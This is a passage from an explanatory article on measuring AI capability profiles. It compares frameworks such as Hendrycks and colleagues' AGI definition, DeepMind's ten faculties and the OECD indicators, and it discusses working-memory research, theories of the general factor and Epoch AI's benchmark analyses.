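Each area divides into narrower abilities, each with its own points and pass marks. In reasoning, for example, deduction is worth two points, induction (working out a rule from examples) four, understanding what other people believe two, and planning and adaptation one each. The induction test uses Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, once as pictures and once described in words. On each version, a system gets no points if it scores below the human median, one point from the median up to the 90th percentile, and two points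 above that. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the sorting rule changes without warning and the player has to work out the new rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adaptation.

Under these rules, a score of 100% is a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks for induction require reaching the 90th percentile on the pattern puzzles, which about nine in ten people in the comparison population do not reach. The mathematics section includes competition algebra and multivariable calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes someone highly proficient in all the areas, not just someone with a degree. They did not give the whole battery to a sample of people, so nobody knows what a typical graduate would score.

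The grading also leaves room for judgement, because the framework is a set of task descriptions with examples rather than a fixed dataset. Different graders can reach different totals, so small differences in the total mean little. An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%. Hendrycks and colleagues see the lack of a fixed dataset as a strength, because AI developers can train models on a published dataset and because graders can switch to better tests as these appear.

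In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models on the ECI, so its score of 57% reflects where AI stood in 2025.

### How a long context can hide missing memory

Chatbots can answer questions about documents hundreds of pages long despite the zero for long-term memory storage, because the document is in the context window during the conversation and the model can use it for every answer. Unless something saves the information elsewhere, it is gone when a new conversation starts.

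Hendrycks and colleagues therefore put the learning and the test in separate sessions and switch off external tools such as web search. In one test, the system reads a new 3,000-word story and answers questions about its plot and characters after the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience. In others, it must reproduce a phone number, or use the email sign-off a user asked for a week earlier. Most adults could easily do at least some of this, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on every part.

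"A Definition of AGI" uses the term "capability contortion" for a system's use of a strength to make up for a weakness. For example, developers can put an entire codebase into the context window so that a model seems to remember the project. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and, according to the paper, will not work for tasks that build up weeks of context. Web search, another example, reduces the number of invented facts but doesn't make the model better at recalling what it learned in training. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on the paper's test for invented facts, which requires a rate below 5% with search switched off.

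### Human intelligence tests given to AI in 2024

Before this framework, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues had given ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a standard human test almost unchanged. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), they used the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. Two clinical psychologists marked the answers and compared them with the norms for people aged 25 to 29. Scores on each part of the scale have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

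Nine of the ten models scored between 139 and 150 for working memory, at or above the 99.5th percentile. Six models could process images, and five of these scored between 50 and 58 for perceptual reasoning, lower than all but a few people in a thousand. The sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81, at the 10th percentile. GPT-4o scored 150 for working memory and 58 for perceptual reasoning, a gap of more than six standard deviations. All six did very badly at identifying what was missing from a picture.

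The smallest model, Gemini Nano, had an even stranger profile. It scored at the 99.9th percentile for general knowledge but the 0.1st for explaining how two things are alike, although both tests belong to the verbal part of the scale. It also repeated digits forwards better than 99% of people but backwards better than only 2%, which in human testing would be interpreted as being able to store the digits but not manipulate them.

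Some of these results reflect how Galatzer-Levy and colleagues adapted the test. People hear the digits once, while the models had them in the prompt throughout, which the researchers acknowledge was an advantage in some tests. They also left in phrases such as "Listen", which put some models at a disadvantage, as they replied that they were text-based and could not hear. The researchers skipped the processing speed tests because they saw no way to give them faithfully, so no model received an overall IQ.

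The models are now obsolete, and their visual scores in particular are out of date. The working memory result is still worth comparing with the later framework. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 only four points out of ten for working memory, despite full marks on the text tasks. Text is worth two points, and the rest go to sounds, images, video and combinations of these. A model can score far above nearly all people or well short of the standard, depending on which tasks the tester counts as working memory.

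### Lists with a wider basis

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a list of ten faculties that does not come from CHC theory. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as noticing that one doesn't know an answer. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

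They also want a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school to take the same tests as the AI systems, with the same instructions and tools. Each system would then get a percentile within that sample for each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample in every faculty, while a weakness in even one would suggest that it can't do some things most people can. They want the tests kept private so that models can't train on them, and they want an outside party to check the results.

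Burnell and colleagues give profiles only for imaginary systems, because they think existing tests are too few and too public. They find that tests are most lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

The two groups disagree about workarounds. Suppose a product saves notes on every conversation and rereads them before it answers. Burnell and colleagues care about how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism, so they would test the whole system with its built-in tools and would probably credit it with memory. Hendrycks and colleagues might see the notes as another contortion. The better approach depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to use the product needs to know if it remembers, while someone trying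 to predict where it will fail also needs to know how it remembers. Burnell and colleagues accept that tools can spoil a test, since looking up a historical date shows that a system can search, not that it remembers the date.

They also leave speed out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still recommend measuring it. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score.

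The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has moved further away from mental testing. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in a trial version, use a five-level scale for each of nine domains: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. The physical domains let the OECD rate robots as well as chatbots.

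Experts described each level and then placed AI systems on the scale using the evidence available. For vision, they sampled 120 applications, of which half were at level 2 and none at level 5. For knowledge and memory, they looked mainly at how systems are built. For metacognition, they rated how much each test question demands, a method also used for many abilities in the ADeLe demand scales. The leading language models were rated at about level 3 for language and knowledge, and at levels 2 to 3 for metacognition. These ratings date from the time of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

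The OECD's levels are easier for a policymaker to understand than a factor loading, but a level can hide as much as an average does. The OECD put both GPT-4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o has good social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. Ratings also depend on the evidence used. The OECD states that AI lacks theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend, yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for it. GPT-5 is a newer model, and it was answering written questions, whereas the OECD scale covers live interaction with people.

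### An average can hide a missing ability

A total score treats strengths and weaknesses as interchangeable. A system that scores 100% in nine areas and 0% in the tenth averages 90%, and so does a system that scores 90% in all ten. If the tenth area is long-term memory storage, the first system can never learn a colleague's name, while the second is slightly imperfect in every area.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes averages that penalise this kind of imbalance. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero. The harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, and low scores pull it down even more. The table applies both means to the two systems above and to a third that scores 10% in its weakest area.

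| Scores in the ten areas | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| All ten at 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The system with the 10% score ranks ahead of the balanced one on the ordinary mean but well behind it on the other two. All three are power means, which raise each score to a power p, average the results and take the p-th root. The ordinary mean has p = 1, the harmonic mean has p = −1, and the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0. Fourati averages the power means over all p from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%, compared with 58% and 27% on the ordinary mean of the scores he used.

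However, his numbers depend on how he handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero, but Fourati reports 16% because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have cut the 16% to 8%. He also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of visual puzzles, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. This match is weak support because percentages on different tests have no common scale.

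Fourati's more basic argument is that abilities depend on one another, and he cites the positive manifold as evidence. That inference is doubtful because the positive manifold is a tendency across people, and one person or a machine could still do well in one area while lacking another entirely. Whether a missing ability holds a system back depends on the task. For example, a system with no long-term memory can translate a letter well.

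Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the objection. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. The average can still mislead people about how close a system is to AGI, but a system with a missing area can't qualify, because their definition requires 100%.

### Abilities that nearly everyone has

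A profile can only show gaps in the abilities it lists, and the human list may leave some out. CHC theory comes mainly from factor analysis, which depends on differences between people. An ability that does not vary from person to person cannot form a factor, however important it is.

For example, suppose 1,000 adults answer a question about what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete. If all of them get it right, the standard deviation is zero and the correlation with any other test is undefined. If two get it wrong, the correlation is defined but must be small. Even if those two also have the lowest scores on a puzzle test with normally distributed scores, the correlation is only about 0.14. For a question that half the people get right, it could be as high as 0.80. To an analyst, the bottle question would seem to have almost nothing to do with general ability, and a test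 designer would probably drop it because it doesn't separate people.

Yet a household robot would do its job poorly if it couldn't predict what happens to dropped glass, remember this morning's conversation, or recognise its own kitchen from a different angle. Healthy adults differ in how well they do such things, and human memory tests measure those differences, but AI systems can lack abilities that almost every healthy adult has. A list based on human differences may therefore give little space to the abilities that separate AI systems from people.

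Supporters of the human list have a good partial reply. They take only the headings from factor analysis and can put any task under them. Many of the tasks in *A Definition of AGI* are easy for almost everyone, such as the one about the glass bottle, counting the r's in "raspberry", and judging whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Hendrycks and colleagues score most tasks against a fixed standard, not by how well the tasks separate people, so a task that every adult passes can still count. The zeros for memory storage show that the method can detect when an AI lacks an ability that people take for granted.

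A human ability list can cover only abilities that fit under one of its headings. Google DeepMind's list treats metacognition, attention and social cognition as separate faculties, but the ten areas that Hendrycks and colleagues base on CHC theory do not. They cover parts of these faculties under other headings, for instance by testing theory of mind under reasoning and invented facts under memory retrieval. Low variation among people is unlikely to fully explain the difference between the lists, since people clearly vary in social skill. But the difference does show that lists built from different starting points have different headings.

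Burnell and colleagues draw on psychological theory, laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. These methods can identify an ability even if healthy people don't differ in it. For example, a patient who can follow a conversation but forgets it within an hour is evidence that storing new memories is a separate ability, even if everyone else in the study can do it. Burnell and colleagues also ask for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. But experiments and patient studies can only distinguish abilities that are separate in human brains, and they expect AI systems to develop some abilities that don't fit anywhere on their list.

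## The view that AI systems have different bottlenecks, so human proxies mislead

A third view of AI capability profiles holds that a test that predicts another ability in people may not predict it in AI systems, because the prediction relies on a limit that people share and AI systems may not have. For example, a few minutes of repeating digits backwards is a fair proxy for people's skill at abstract puzzles.

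The argument has three premises. The first is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once, which limits how well they reason. The second is that AI systems have plenty of room for information but run short of something else. The third is that an easy test is a reliable guide to a hard task only if both have the same bottleneck, meaning the resource whose shortage limits performance. If all three are true, an AI system's superb score on a human memory test is weak evidence of how well it reasons.

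### The argument from shared architecture

*Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is one of the clearest written versions of the general argument. It responds to *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that defends intelligence as a coherent concept and a useful one for thinking about AI. Alexander cites the SAT, an American university entrance exam, where mathematics and verbal scores correlate at 0.72.

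According to the LessWrong post, people do have a general factor, and much of it comes from their common architecture. Almost everyone can see, use language, form long-term memories, control their limbs and guess roughly how objects will behave. An AI system may lack any of these abilities. The post's example is a "football quotient" that combines a written test with a physical one. Among American adults, those who know the rules of football better probably also play better, because many people learn the rules by playing. The written test would therefore be a usable proxy for their playing ability, but not for that of GPT-4, which would probably score near the top and can't kick a ball.

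AI systems also have bottlenecks other than lacking a body. When the post appeared, GPT-4 may have done very well on the US bar exam, but it had no long-term memory and could not have represented a client over several meetings. Voyager, an AI agent that played the video game Minecraft by writing code, could mine diamonds but couldn't build a house because its vision was so poor. These examples are dated, since later models process images much better, but the reasoning still applies. A person who passes the bar exam can almost certainly remember a client from one week to the next, but GPT-4's result was no evidence that it could.

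In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a far simpler program, with about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, that beat the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It mostly completed number and letter sequences and added missing beginnings or endings to words. Sanghi and Dowe credited it with chance scores on the question types it couldn't attempt. Number sequences test reasoning in people, but the program checked each one against a short list of known patterns, and it had no other abilities for the score to predict.

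A shared architecture can produce correlations between tasks because each part serves many tasks and works better in some people than in others. A part that worked equally well in everyone would add no differences between test-takers. By that reasoning, language models with similar designs could have a general factor among themselves, as Ilić and Gignac found. This is consistent with the LessWrong post, where "intelligence" is accepted as a useful word for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4. The post's argument is strongest against inferences from one kind of system to another.

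To say which human proxies will fail, though, the argument has to identify the part that limits people. The best-studied candidate is working memory.

### How much people can hold in mind

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind. In 2001 Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that the person remembering them sees as belonging together. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123. It contains twelve digits, but someone who recognises an emergency number and James Bond's code name has only four chunks to remember. The digits 9 1 7 0 3 1 2 are harder to group.

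The two estimates are compatible because they describe different conditions. People can usually repeat about seven unrelated digits because they silently rehearse and group them. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* cites Cowan's finding that the limit is three to five items when experimenters minimise grouping and help from long-term memory. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people learned some words in pairs, then tried to recall lists of them while saying something else aloud to prevent rehearsal. They recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was one word or a familiar pair.

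Capacity also depends on the material. People can recall around eight digits but only about six concrete words, and can hold four or five colours but only one or two shaded cubes. Psychologists disagree about the cause of the limit. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, list three possibilities: memories may fade with time, interfere with one another, or compete for a limited mental resource. Whatever the cause, these capacities are all tiny compared with a context window of a million tokens, even if a token is usually a smaller unit than a chunk.

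### How closely working memory tracks reasoning

The claim that this small capacity largely determines reasoning goes back to a 1990 paper by Kyllonen and Christal. They tested four samples of people on selections from 15 reasoning tests and six working memory tasks. They estimated one factor for reasoning and one for working memory, and the two correlated at 0.80 to 0.90. The paper's title proposed that reasoning ability is "(little more than)" working memory capacity.

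Later estimates varied much more widely. *Working Memory and Intelligence* (Ackerman, Beier and Boyle, 2005) combined 86 samples to test whether the two were the same thing, and found a much lower correlation. In replies published the same year, Kane and colleagues combined 14 data sets specifically on fluid intelligence, and Oberauer and colleagues re-analysed Ackerman's data. The table gives each correlation from Hagemann and colleagues' review and its square, which is the share of variance the two abilities have in common.

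| Analysis | Data | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyllonen and Christal (1990) | Four samples | 0.80 to 0.90 | 64 to 81% |
| Ackerman and colleagues | 86 samples | 0.48 | 23% |
| Kane and colleagues (2005) | 14 data sets | 0.72 | 52% |
| Oberauer and colleagues (2005) | Ackerman's data again | 0.85 | 72% |

Much of the disagreement is about what to correlate. Ackerman's group averaged correlations between individual memory tasks and individual ability tests. The two replies estimated the correlation between the factors behind the tests, which is higher because factors leave out whatever is specific to one test. Suppose the factors correlate at 0.85 and every test has a loading of 0.75 on its factor. Two individual tests would then correlate at 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.48. The loadings are invented, but the example shows that the lowest and highest of the three 2005 estimates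 could describe the same people.

The high estimates also have a weakness, because Kyllonen and Christal used arithmetic in tests of both reasoning and working memory. One reasoning test had word problems about things like average working hours, and one memory task had calculations such as 8 ÷ 4. People who are good at arithmetic would do well on both, even if working memory had nothing to do with reasoning. Hagemann and colleagues conclude that the two abilities share about 50 to 60% of their variance at the level of factors. This is a very strong relation by the standards of psychology, but it leaves a good deal of the variation in reasoning ability unexplained.

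Storage does not seem to explain why working memory is related to intelligence. Repeating digits backwards loads almost twice as heavily on general intelligence as repeating them forwards. In 1999, Engle and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between working memory and fluid intelligence, and tests of simple short-term storage explained nothing further. They inferred that the important part was the central executive, a hypothetical component of working memory that controls attention.

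*Which working memory functions predict intelligence* (2008) questions that explanation as well. It argues that working memory supports reasoning by building temporary links between pieces of information, such as which object is to the left of which. On either account, a human memory score reflects more than the number of items a person can store.

### Four explanations of the general factor

The bottleneck argument is meant to apply to human proxies in general, not only to working memory. Whether it does depends on why scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, a pattern called the positive manifold. Psychologists have proposed four main explanations, and all of them can account for this pattern.

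Spearman proposed a single cause, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy that every intellectual task draws on. Later researchers proposed mental speed or working memory instead. The account is simple, and it predicts that any test with a high loading on the general factor will be a good proxy for many others. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, its main problem is that after a century of research, researchers have not agreed on what the cause is, how it works in the brain or how it develops.

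Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a single common cause. He supposed that the mind contains many small processes, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a sample of them. If there are 100 independent bonds that vary equally from person to person, and each test adds up the strengths of 50 chosen at random, two tests will have about 25 bonds in common. Half of the variance in each score then comes from shared bonds, so the correlation is about 25 / 50 = 0.5. This is close to the typical correlation between human tests, even though no bond is used in every test.

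Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck criticised this idea on several grounds. A narrow test should use few bonds, yet some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor. Tests that look unrelated can correlate strongly, while similar tasks, such as repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, often correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes removes one specific ability, which would be surprising if every ability used a broad sample of the same processes.

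A third explanation is that abilities help one another grow as a person develops, a process called mutualism. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006), by Han van der Maas and colleagues, shows mathematically that this process can produce correlations between abilities. For example, a good vocabulary helps a child follow more explanations and so get better at reasoning, and better reasoning helps the child work out more new words. The two abilities could therefore become correlated even if they started out unrelated.

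*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested whether vocabulary and reasoning help each other grow in 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were retested about a year and a half later. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more on matrix puzzles, and those who started out better at the puzzles gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model explained the changes better than either a single general factor or investment theory, in which people use fluid ability to acquire knowledge but gain no fluid ability from it. The study covers only two abilities and starts in adolescence, when the positive manifold already exists.

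The newest of the four is process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in *Process Overlap Theory* (2016). Like Thomson, they argue that tests draw on overlapping sets of processes, but they give a special role to a few executive processes, such as updating working memory or suppressing a tempting wrong answer. Tests of every kind use these processes, so all scores correlate. Verbal tests also share verbal processes, so they correlate more strongly with one another (Burgoyne, 2022). In this theory, the general factor summarizes test scores and does not correspond to any one thing in the mind.

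*How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap* describes executive processes as a bottleneck that constrains performance on many different tasks. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, strength in one verbal process can make up for weakness in another, but executive processes cannot compensate for each other in this way. Suppose a puzzle requires both updating and suppression, and a person has a 95% chance of managing the first and a 40% chance of managing the second. If the two are independent, the chance of solving the puzzle is 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%. Perfect updating would raise it only to 40%, while raising the chance of successful suppression to 60% would bring it to 57%.

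Process overlap theory gives the bottleneck argument its most direct support. If human test scores correlate because the same few executive processes limit performance across tests, there is no reason to expect the same correlations in a system with different limits. But the evidence for these executive processes is mixed. The 2008 study of working memory functions found that one common measure of executive control, the extra time people take when switching between two tasks, was unrelated to intelligence, although a broader measure of switching correlated moderately with reasoning.

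Thomson's theory and mutualism support a weaker conclusion, that correlations between human abilities need not carry over to systems that use different processes and learn differently. Thomson's theory attributes these correlations to the mixture of processes behind each test, while mutualism attributes them to the way abilities help each other develop during childhood. Neither theory requires a bottleneck. The argument is weakest if the correlations have a single cause and that cause is some general efficiency that any information processor could have, because a proxy for it might then work in both people and AI systems. More than one explanation may be right, as *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* acknowledges.

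### A model with two limits

A small model with invented numbers shows how a proxy can work perfectly in one group and fail in another. Each test-taker has a memory W, the number of items it can hold, and a control C, the number it can handle without losing track. Performance is the size of the largest puzzle a test-taker can solve. Solving a puzzle requires both memory and control, so performance is the smaller of W and C.

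| Test-taker | Memory (W) | Control (C) | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Person 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| AI system 1 | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| AI system 2 | 2,000 | 3 | 3 |
| AI system 3 | 4,000 | 4 | 4 |

For the three people, performance always equals memory, so the two have a correlation of +1. A psychologist who tested only people would rightly conclude that memory span is an excellent measure of their reasoning, but would see no use for a test of control, because all three people score the same on it.

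For the AI systems, performance always equals control, so the control test that seemed useless in people would have predicted all three results exactly. The systems can hold 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 items in memory and solve puzzles with up to 5, 3 and 4 items, respectively, so the correlation between memory and performance is about −0.33. The human rule that performance equals memory predicts that the third system can solve a puzzle with 4,000 items, but its limit is four.

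The correlation is negative only because of the numbers in this example. If the AI systems had control scores of 3, 4 and 5, in that order, memory and performance would correlate at +0.98. This could easily happen in practice, since a developer who gives a new model more memory probably improves it in other ways too. Yet doubling every system's memory would still not raise any system's performance. A human proxy can therefore keep predicting AI performance for some time without measuring what limits it, and then fail when a developer expands memory alone.

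The result also depends on the rule that performance is the smaller of the two numbers. If it were their average, the AI systems' huge memories would outweigh everything else, and memory would predict their performance almost perfectly. The bottleneck argument therefore depends on the assumption that plenty of one resource cannot make up for a shortage of another. That is plausible for a long chain of reasoning, in which one slip can ruin the answer, but less so for finding a fact in a long report, where having the whole text available is much of what the task requires.

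### AI systems may have a bottleneck of their own

One objection is that AI systems may also have a single limit that affects all their abilities. A commenter on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* suggests that the raw amount of computation could be AI's equivalent of *g*. The commenter also thinks the post compares brains at the wrong level. Neurons have basically the same design throughout one person's brain, but that design varies from person to person, which might explain why *g* correlates even with reaction speed. More computing power could likewise improve a neural network at everything it does.

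A limit of that kind could give AI systems a general factor and proxies of their own. This is consistent with the bottleneck argument, which is only that human proxies need not work for AI systems. In the model above, a control test is an ideal proxy among AI systems, but nobody could have found that out by testing the three people.

The argument would face a more serious problem if AI systems had the same bottleneck as people. A model that accepts a million tokens may be able to work with only a few pieces of information at a time, in which case its effective W would be small. Only experiments on how models use their context can settle whether this is so. The argument from shared architecture is not enough, because two very different designs can have the same limit.

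### People already extend memory with paper

Another objection is that people rarely reason without help. They write down intermediate results, draw diagrams and look things up, so setting four chunks against a million tokens compares an unaided person with a well-equipped machine. With a notebook, each person in the model might have a W of 1,000. All three would then score 6, because control would be the limit, and memory span would no longer predict their scores.

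Paper does remove some limits. Most people can multiply two four-digit numbers with a pencil but not in their heads. However, it removes the need to store information, which is the part of working memory most weakly related to reasoning. In matrix puzzles, for example, the shapes normally stay in view, so nobody has to memorise them, yet scores still correlate with working memory. The difficulty seems to be keeping several possible rules in mind and comparing them, and a written note doesn't help until the person reads it and brings it back to mind.

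This reply defends the argument's claim about humans but weakens its claim about AI. If a page of notes does not remove the human limit, a long context window may not remove it for a language model, because the window also keeps text available without guaranteeing that the model can combine the right parts. A large window is then poor evidence that AI systems lack the limit.

### Whether working memory causes reasoning

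The correlations don't establish that small working memories hold people's reasoning back, as the argument has assumed so far. Good reasoners might find better strategies for memory tasks, and Kyllonen and Christal acknowledged that the causation could run in this direction. Or a third factor, such as effort, could affect both. Either possibility would undermine the claim that memory is the human bottleneck. But human memory tests could still mislead when given to AI systems, which might lack whatever does connect memory and reasoning in people.

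If working memory does limit reasoning, training it should make people better at reasoning. In 2008 Jaeggi and colleagues reported that it did. Their participants practised a task called dual n-back for about 25 minutes a day, over 8 to 19 days. The task presents two streams at once, usually positions on a screen and spoken letters, and the player has to notice when an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier. The participants improved more on matrix-type intelligence tests than people who did no training, and those who practised for more days gained more. However, they did not improve on reading span, a standard working memory test, which is odd if the gains came from a larger working memory.

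Attempts to reproduce the result mostly failed. Chooi and Thompson (2012) included a comparison group that practised an easy, fixed version of the task, which controls for the effects of effort and expectation. After 20 days, the fully trained group was 44% better at dual n-back but no better than the others on matrix puzzles or a different memory test. Redick and colleagues (2013) gave participants 20 sessions and eight tests of fluid intelligence, and the trained group's average scores fell slightly on six of them. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, young adults kept their improvement on the trained task for at least six months, but the training did not improve their scores on any other test.

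A 2016 meta-analysis of 87 studies by Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found the same pattern. Trained people improved more than people who did some other activity, by about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks very like those they had practised and about 0.3 on other working memory tasks. The average gain was below 0.1 on verbal ability, non-verbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic. *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory* also found gains on an untrained memory test but none on matrix puzzles.

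These results are good evidence that current training programmes do not make people more intelligent. They are weaker evidence about what causes reasoning, because the training barely changed working memory. If working memory fully explained Kane and colleagues' correlation of 0.72, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations in memory should raise reasoning by 0.3 × 0.72, or about 0.2. The observed gain of less than 0.1 is not much smaller, and a single experiment would need roughly 330 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 0.2. The gain of 0.3 may also overstate the change in capacity. *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory* suggests that some people may only learn strategies that work on certain memory tasks.

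Overloading working memory for a few minutes is a more direct test than trying to enlarge it over weeks. Hagemann and colleagues asked 60 students to solve matrix puzzles while a metronome beat once a second. A quarter said a random digit from 0 to 9 on each beat, which requires constant control because people tend to fall into patterns. Another quarter repeatedly counted from 1 to 4, which occupies memory for speech, and another pressed four keys in a fixed order, which occupies memory for positions. The rest ignored the metronome.

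The random digits lowered the puzzle scores, and the difference between that group and the others accounted for 15% of the variance. Counting and key-pressing had no detectable effect, although with about 15 students in each group the experiment could have missed a small one. In a second study, the same distractions accounted for 40% of the variance in scores on working memory tasks. If reasoning were only working memory, the two percentages should have been similar. Hagemann and colleagues conclude that working memory affects performance on reasoning tests, but that other things must also contribute.

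The experiment also suggests that the two-limit model may be wrong about people. In that model, people are short of memory but have plenty of control, whereas the students did worse when they had to share control between two tasks and coped well when they had to share storage. If control is the scarce resource in people, it may be scarce in AI systems too. A test that demands control could then be a better proxy for AI reasoning than one that mainly demands storage, though only data from AI systems can confirm this.

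## What produces the general factor in AI scores

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and as with people, this pattern could have more than one cause. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two extremes. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does not improve the others. Scores could still rise together in that world, because customers want models that can do many things and developers therefore work on all the abilities.

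Training an AI system on a single task can produce either narrow or broad ability. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

If mathematics and coding depend on the same underlying ability, a model's mathematics score is evidence of how well it codes. If the two scores correlate only because developers work on both skills, a company that stopped paying for coding data could end the correlation, and the mathematics score would no longer be a useful proxy for coding.

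### Why correlations can't separate the two worlds

Suppose three models have the following scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 70 |

In the deep world, models A, B and C have general abilities of 1, 2 and 3, and each extra unit adds 20 points to both the mathematics and coding scores. In the contingent world, their developers bought one, two and three batches of data in each subject, respectively, and each batch adds 20 points only to the score in its own subject. Both worlds produce the same scores and the same correlation of +1.

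A's scores would differ between the two worlds if its developer bought a second batch of mathematics data and no more coding data. In the deep world, A's ability would rise to 2, and it would score 60 in mathematics and 50 in coding. In the contingent world, it would score 60 and 30. Researchers can tell the two worlds apart only with an experiment that changes one kind of training.

Differences in developers' overall investment can make skills correlate even if developers don't divide their efforts perfectly evenly. If three-quarters of the variance in each skill comes from how much a developer invests overall, and the rest is specific to that skill, every pair of skills correlates at 0.75. That is about the typical correlation in AI data, and it arises here without any skill helping another.

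### Epoch's second component

Epoch AI looked for signs of separate abilities by running a principal component analysis on the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Epoch estimated missing scores from the five most similar models.

The first component explained about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. That share is close to the human figure and well below what Epoch's typical correlation of 0.73 would imply, but the two analyses used different sets of benchmarks, and this one included estimated scores.

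The second component was only just larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights for agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a long series of actions, such as operating a computer or building a factory in the video game Factorio. It had negative weights for two vision benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch calls it "Claudiness".

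Epoch takes this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. The evidence is weak, both because the component's size is borderline and because the sample contains closely related models. Two of the top five are the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two of the bottom five are the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o. If one model has an unusual profile, including its successor makes that profile look more like a general pattern. In the ECI, Epoch AI also counts versions released on different days separately, although it merges different settings of one model.

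*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, reports that scores depart further from a single dimension. Its four axes are abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. They predict scores left out of the fitting much better than a single axis does. However, the data also include human scores, and some puzzles that are hard for models are easy for people, so a single axis would fit badly even if the models differed in only one way.

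The data are also sparse, with only 6% of the possible scores available. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. One such assumption is that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. The question-answering axis may reflect timing more than ability, since the benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results from models released after mid-2024.

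### Krakauer's rise and fall of the general factor

Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all five of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

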